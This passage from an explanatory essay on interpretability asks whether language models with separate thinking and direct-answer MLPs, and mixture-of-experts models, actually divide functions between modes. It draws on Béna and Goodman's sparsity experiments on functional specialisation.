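A fairer control would have the same two MLPs per layer but assign each question to one of them at random, and use that MLP for the question in both modes. It would have as many weights as the model divided by mode and use as many at a time. If the control's direct answers leaked as much as the ordinary model's, the benefit would come from the division by mode. If they leaked less, some of the benefit would come from the added capacity.

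The researchers also averaged the weights of the two specialists. On AIME, the merged model wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per problem, compared with 941 for the direct specialist and 28,895 for the reasoning specialist. Its accuracy, 9.3 per cent, was also between theirs. These results would be expected if the specialists differed in an adjustable setting. However, the average length could also come from a mixture of very short and very long answers, and the merged model did worse than the reasoning specialist on both mathematics tests.

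### Two parts by construction

Deleting the thinking MLPs from one of these models would leave its direct answers unchanged, because direct-answer mode never uses those MLPs. Deleting the direct-answer MLPs would likewise leave thinking mode unchanged. This is a perfect double dissociation, but it exists because the designers gave each mode its own MLPs. A manufacturer could similarly build a calculator with one chip for degrees and another for radians, and we would learn nothing from it about calculators with a single chip.

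The design's success shows that two sets of MLPs are sufficient for cleaner modes. It doesn't show that Qwen3's single set was already divided between the modes. If anything, the leakage in Qwen3 suggests that the set was not cleanly divided, since a model with two separate parts and a reliable switch should show little leakage.

Some leakage remained even with separate MLPs, and the amount depended on the starting model. On AIME, direct answers contained an average of 0.02 reflective words when the researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.35 from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 0.39 from the hybrid Qwen3-4B. They suspect that the shared attention heads still carry some reasoning behavior. The direct-answer MLPs are another possible source, because they began as copies of MLPs from a model that already reasoned.

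Giving the model a prompt with the thinking tag while the software uses the direct-answer MLPs would help decide between these explanations. Long reasoning would point to the attention heads, which can read the tag, as the source of the mode. A short answer would mean that the MLPs largely control it.

### Separate places and separate functions

The two sets of MLPs are physically separate, but training could still give them much the same abilities, because each has to supply facts and arithmetic for its own mode. Sternberg describes a hypothesis from neuroscience that operations in separate places in the brain carry out separate functions. Béna and Goodman (2021) tested a version of this hypothesis in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, using artificial networks in which they could control exactly how separate the parts were.

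Their network had two halves of 100 neurons each. Each half received a different handwritten digit, and the network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The halves had to communicate, but each needed only the parity of the other's digit, so each could specialise in recognising its own. The researchers varied the proportion $p$ of possible connections between the halves, from one in each direction to all 10,000.

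They measured specialisation in three ways. In the first, they trained a small readout to name a digit from five neurons at the end of one half. In the second, they looked for the 5 per cent of the network's weights that best recognised one digit, and counted how many were in each half. In the third, they checked whether a half's activity stayed similar when one digit stayed the same and the other changed. For each measure, let $M_{\text{own}}$ be a half's result for its own digit and $M_{\text{other}}$ its result for the other one. Then

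$$\text{specialisation} = \frac{M_{\text{own}} - M_{\text{other}}}{M_{\text{own}} + M_{\text{other}}}.$$

If one half contained 90 per cent of the best weights for its own digit and 30 per cent of those for the other digit, its specialisation would be (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.5. A value of 1 means the half serves only its own digit, and 0 means it serves both equally.

More separation produced more specialisation on all three measures, but far from proportionally. On the first and third measures, specialisation began to rise only when $p$ fell below 0.01, which leaves fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. On the second, it rose earlier but did not become substantial until $p$ had fallen to about 0.11.

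Béna and Goodman compare these results with a standard score for structural modularity, the degree to which connections stay within parts instead of running between them. For two equal halves it is

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p},$$

which ranges from 0 to a maximum of 0.5. A network with $Q = 0.35$, where about 18 per cent of the possible connections between the halves exist, looks clearly divided on a wiring diagram. Its halves nevertheless had little or no specialisation. Someone who inspected only the wiring would have counted two systems where the functions were thoroughly mixed.

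The task was small, and the two halves ran at the same time, so either could depend on the other's computation. The two sets of MLPs in *Path-Lock Expert* never run in the same response, so they cannot mix in this way, but they also cannot divide the work, and both need to be able to do arithmetic, for example. They probably differ in how they express an answer but store much of the same knowledge.

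Researchers could test this by editing a fact in one set of MLPs and asking about it in both modes. If the answer changed in only one mode, the fact would have separate copies. These copies could be changed separately but would do the same job, like the two additions in the networks of Csordás and colleagues, so they would not count as two systems.

### Specialisation in mixture-of-experts models

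A mixture-of-experts model such as Hunyuan-A13B also has physically separate parts, and unlike the copies in *Path-Lock Expert*, many of them contribute to the same response. The experts in a layer are not directly connected, but every later layer can read their outputs from the residual stream. This channel carries 4,096 numbers, so it is much wider than the few connections that forced the halves of Béna and Goodman's network to specialise. If their finding carries over, separating the experts is not enough to give them separate functions.

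A router can also cause experts to specialise. A token mainly trains the experts that receive it, so a small early difference between experts can grow. An expert that happens to handle algebra slightly better may receive more algebra and improve further. Béna and Goodman's network had no such feedback, because both halves learned from every example.

Developers usually limit this tendency. *Path-Lock Expert* explains that learned routers typically need an extra loss term to balance the work among experts. Suppose half of a layer's experts served only direct answers, and direct answers made up 7 per cent of the training tokens, as in the estimate for the mixed data above. Those experts would receive 7 per cent of the work instead of 50. A balancing term would penalise this imbalance and push the router to send them some of the reasoning as well. A balanced mixture of experts is therefore less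 likely to divide cleanly between modes than the word "expert" suggests, unless the training data contain similar amounts of both or the balancing is weak.

The direct evidence is limited but points the same way. When researchers logged routing in a Qwen3.5 model, reasoning and final answers used overlapping groups of experts. This overlap doesn't show what the experts do, because an expert could be essential for reasoning but active and unnecessary during answers. The two-way test would be to fine-tune only the experts that thinking mode uses most, then only those that direct-answer mode uses most, and measure both modes each time. The router would have to stay fixed, or it could respond to the fine-tuning by sending the same tokens to different experts.
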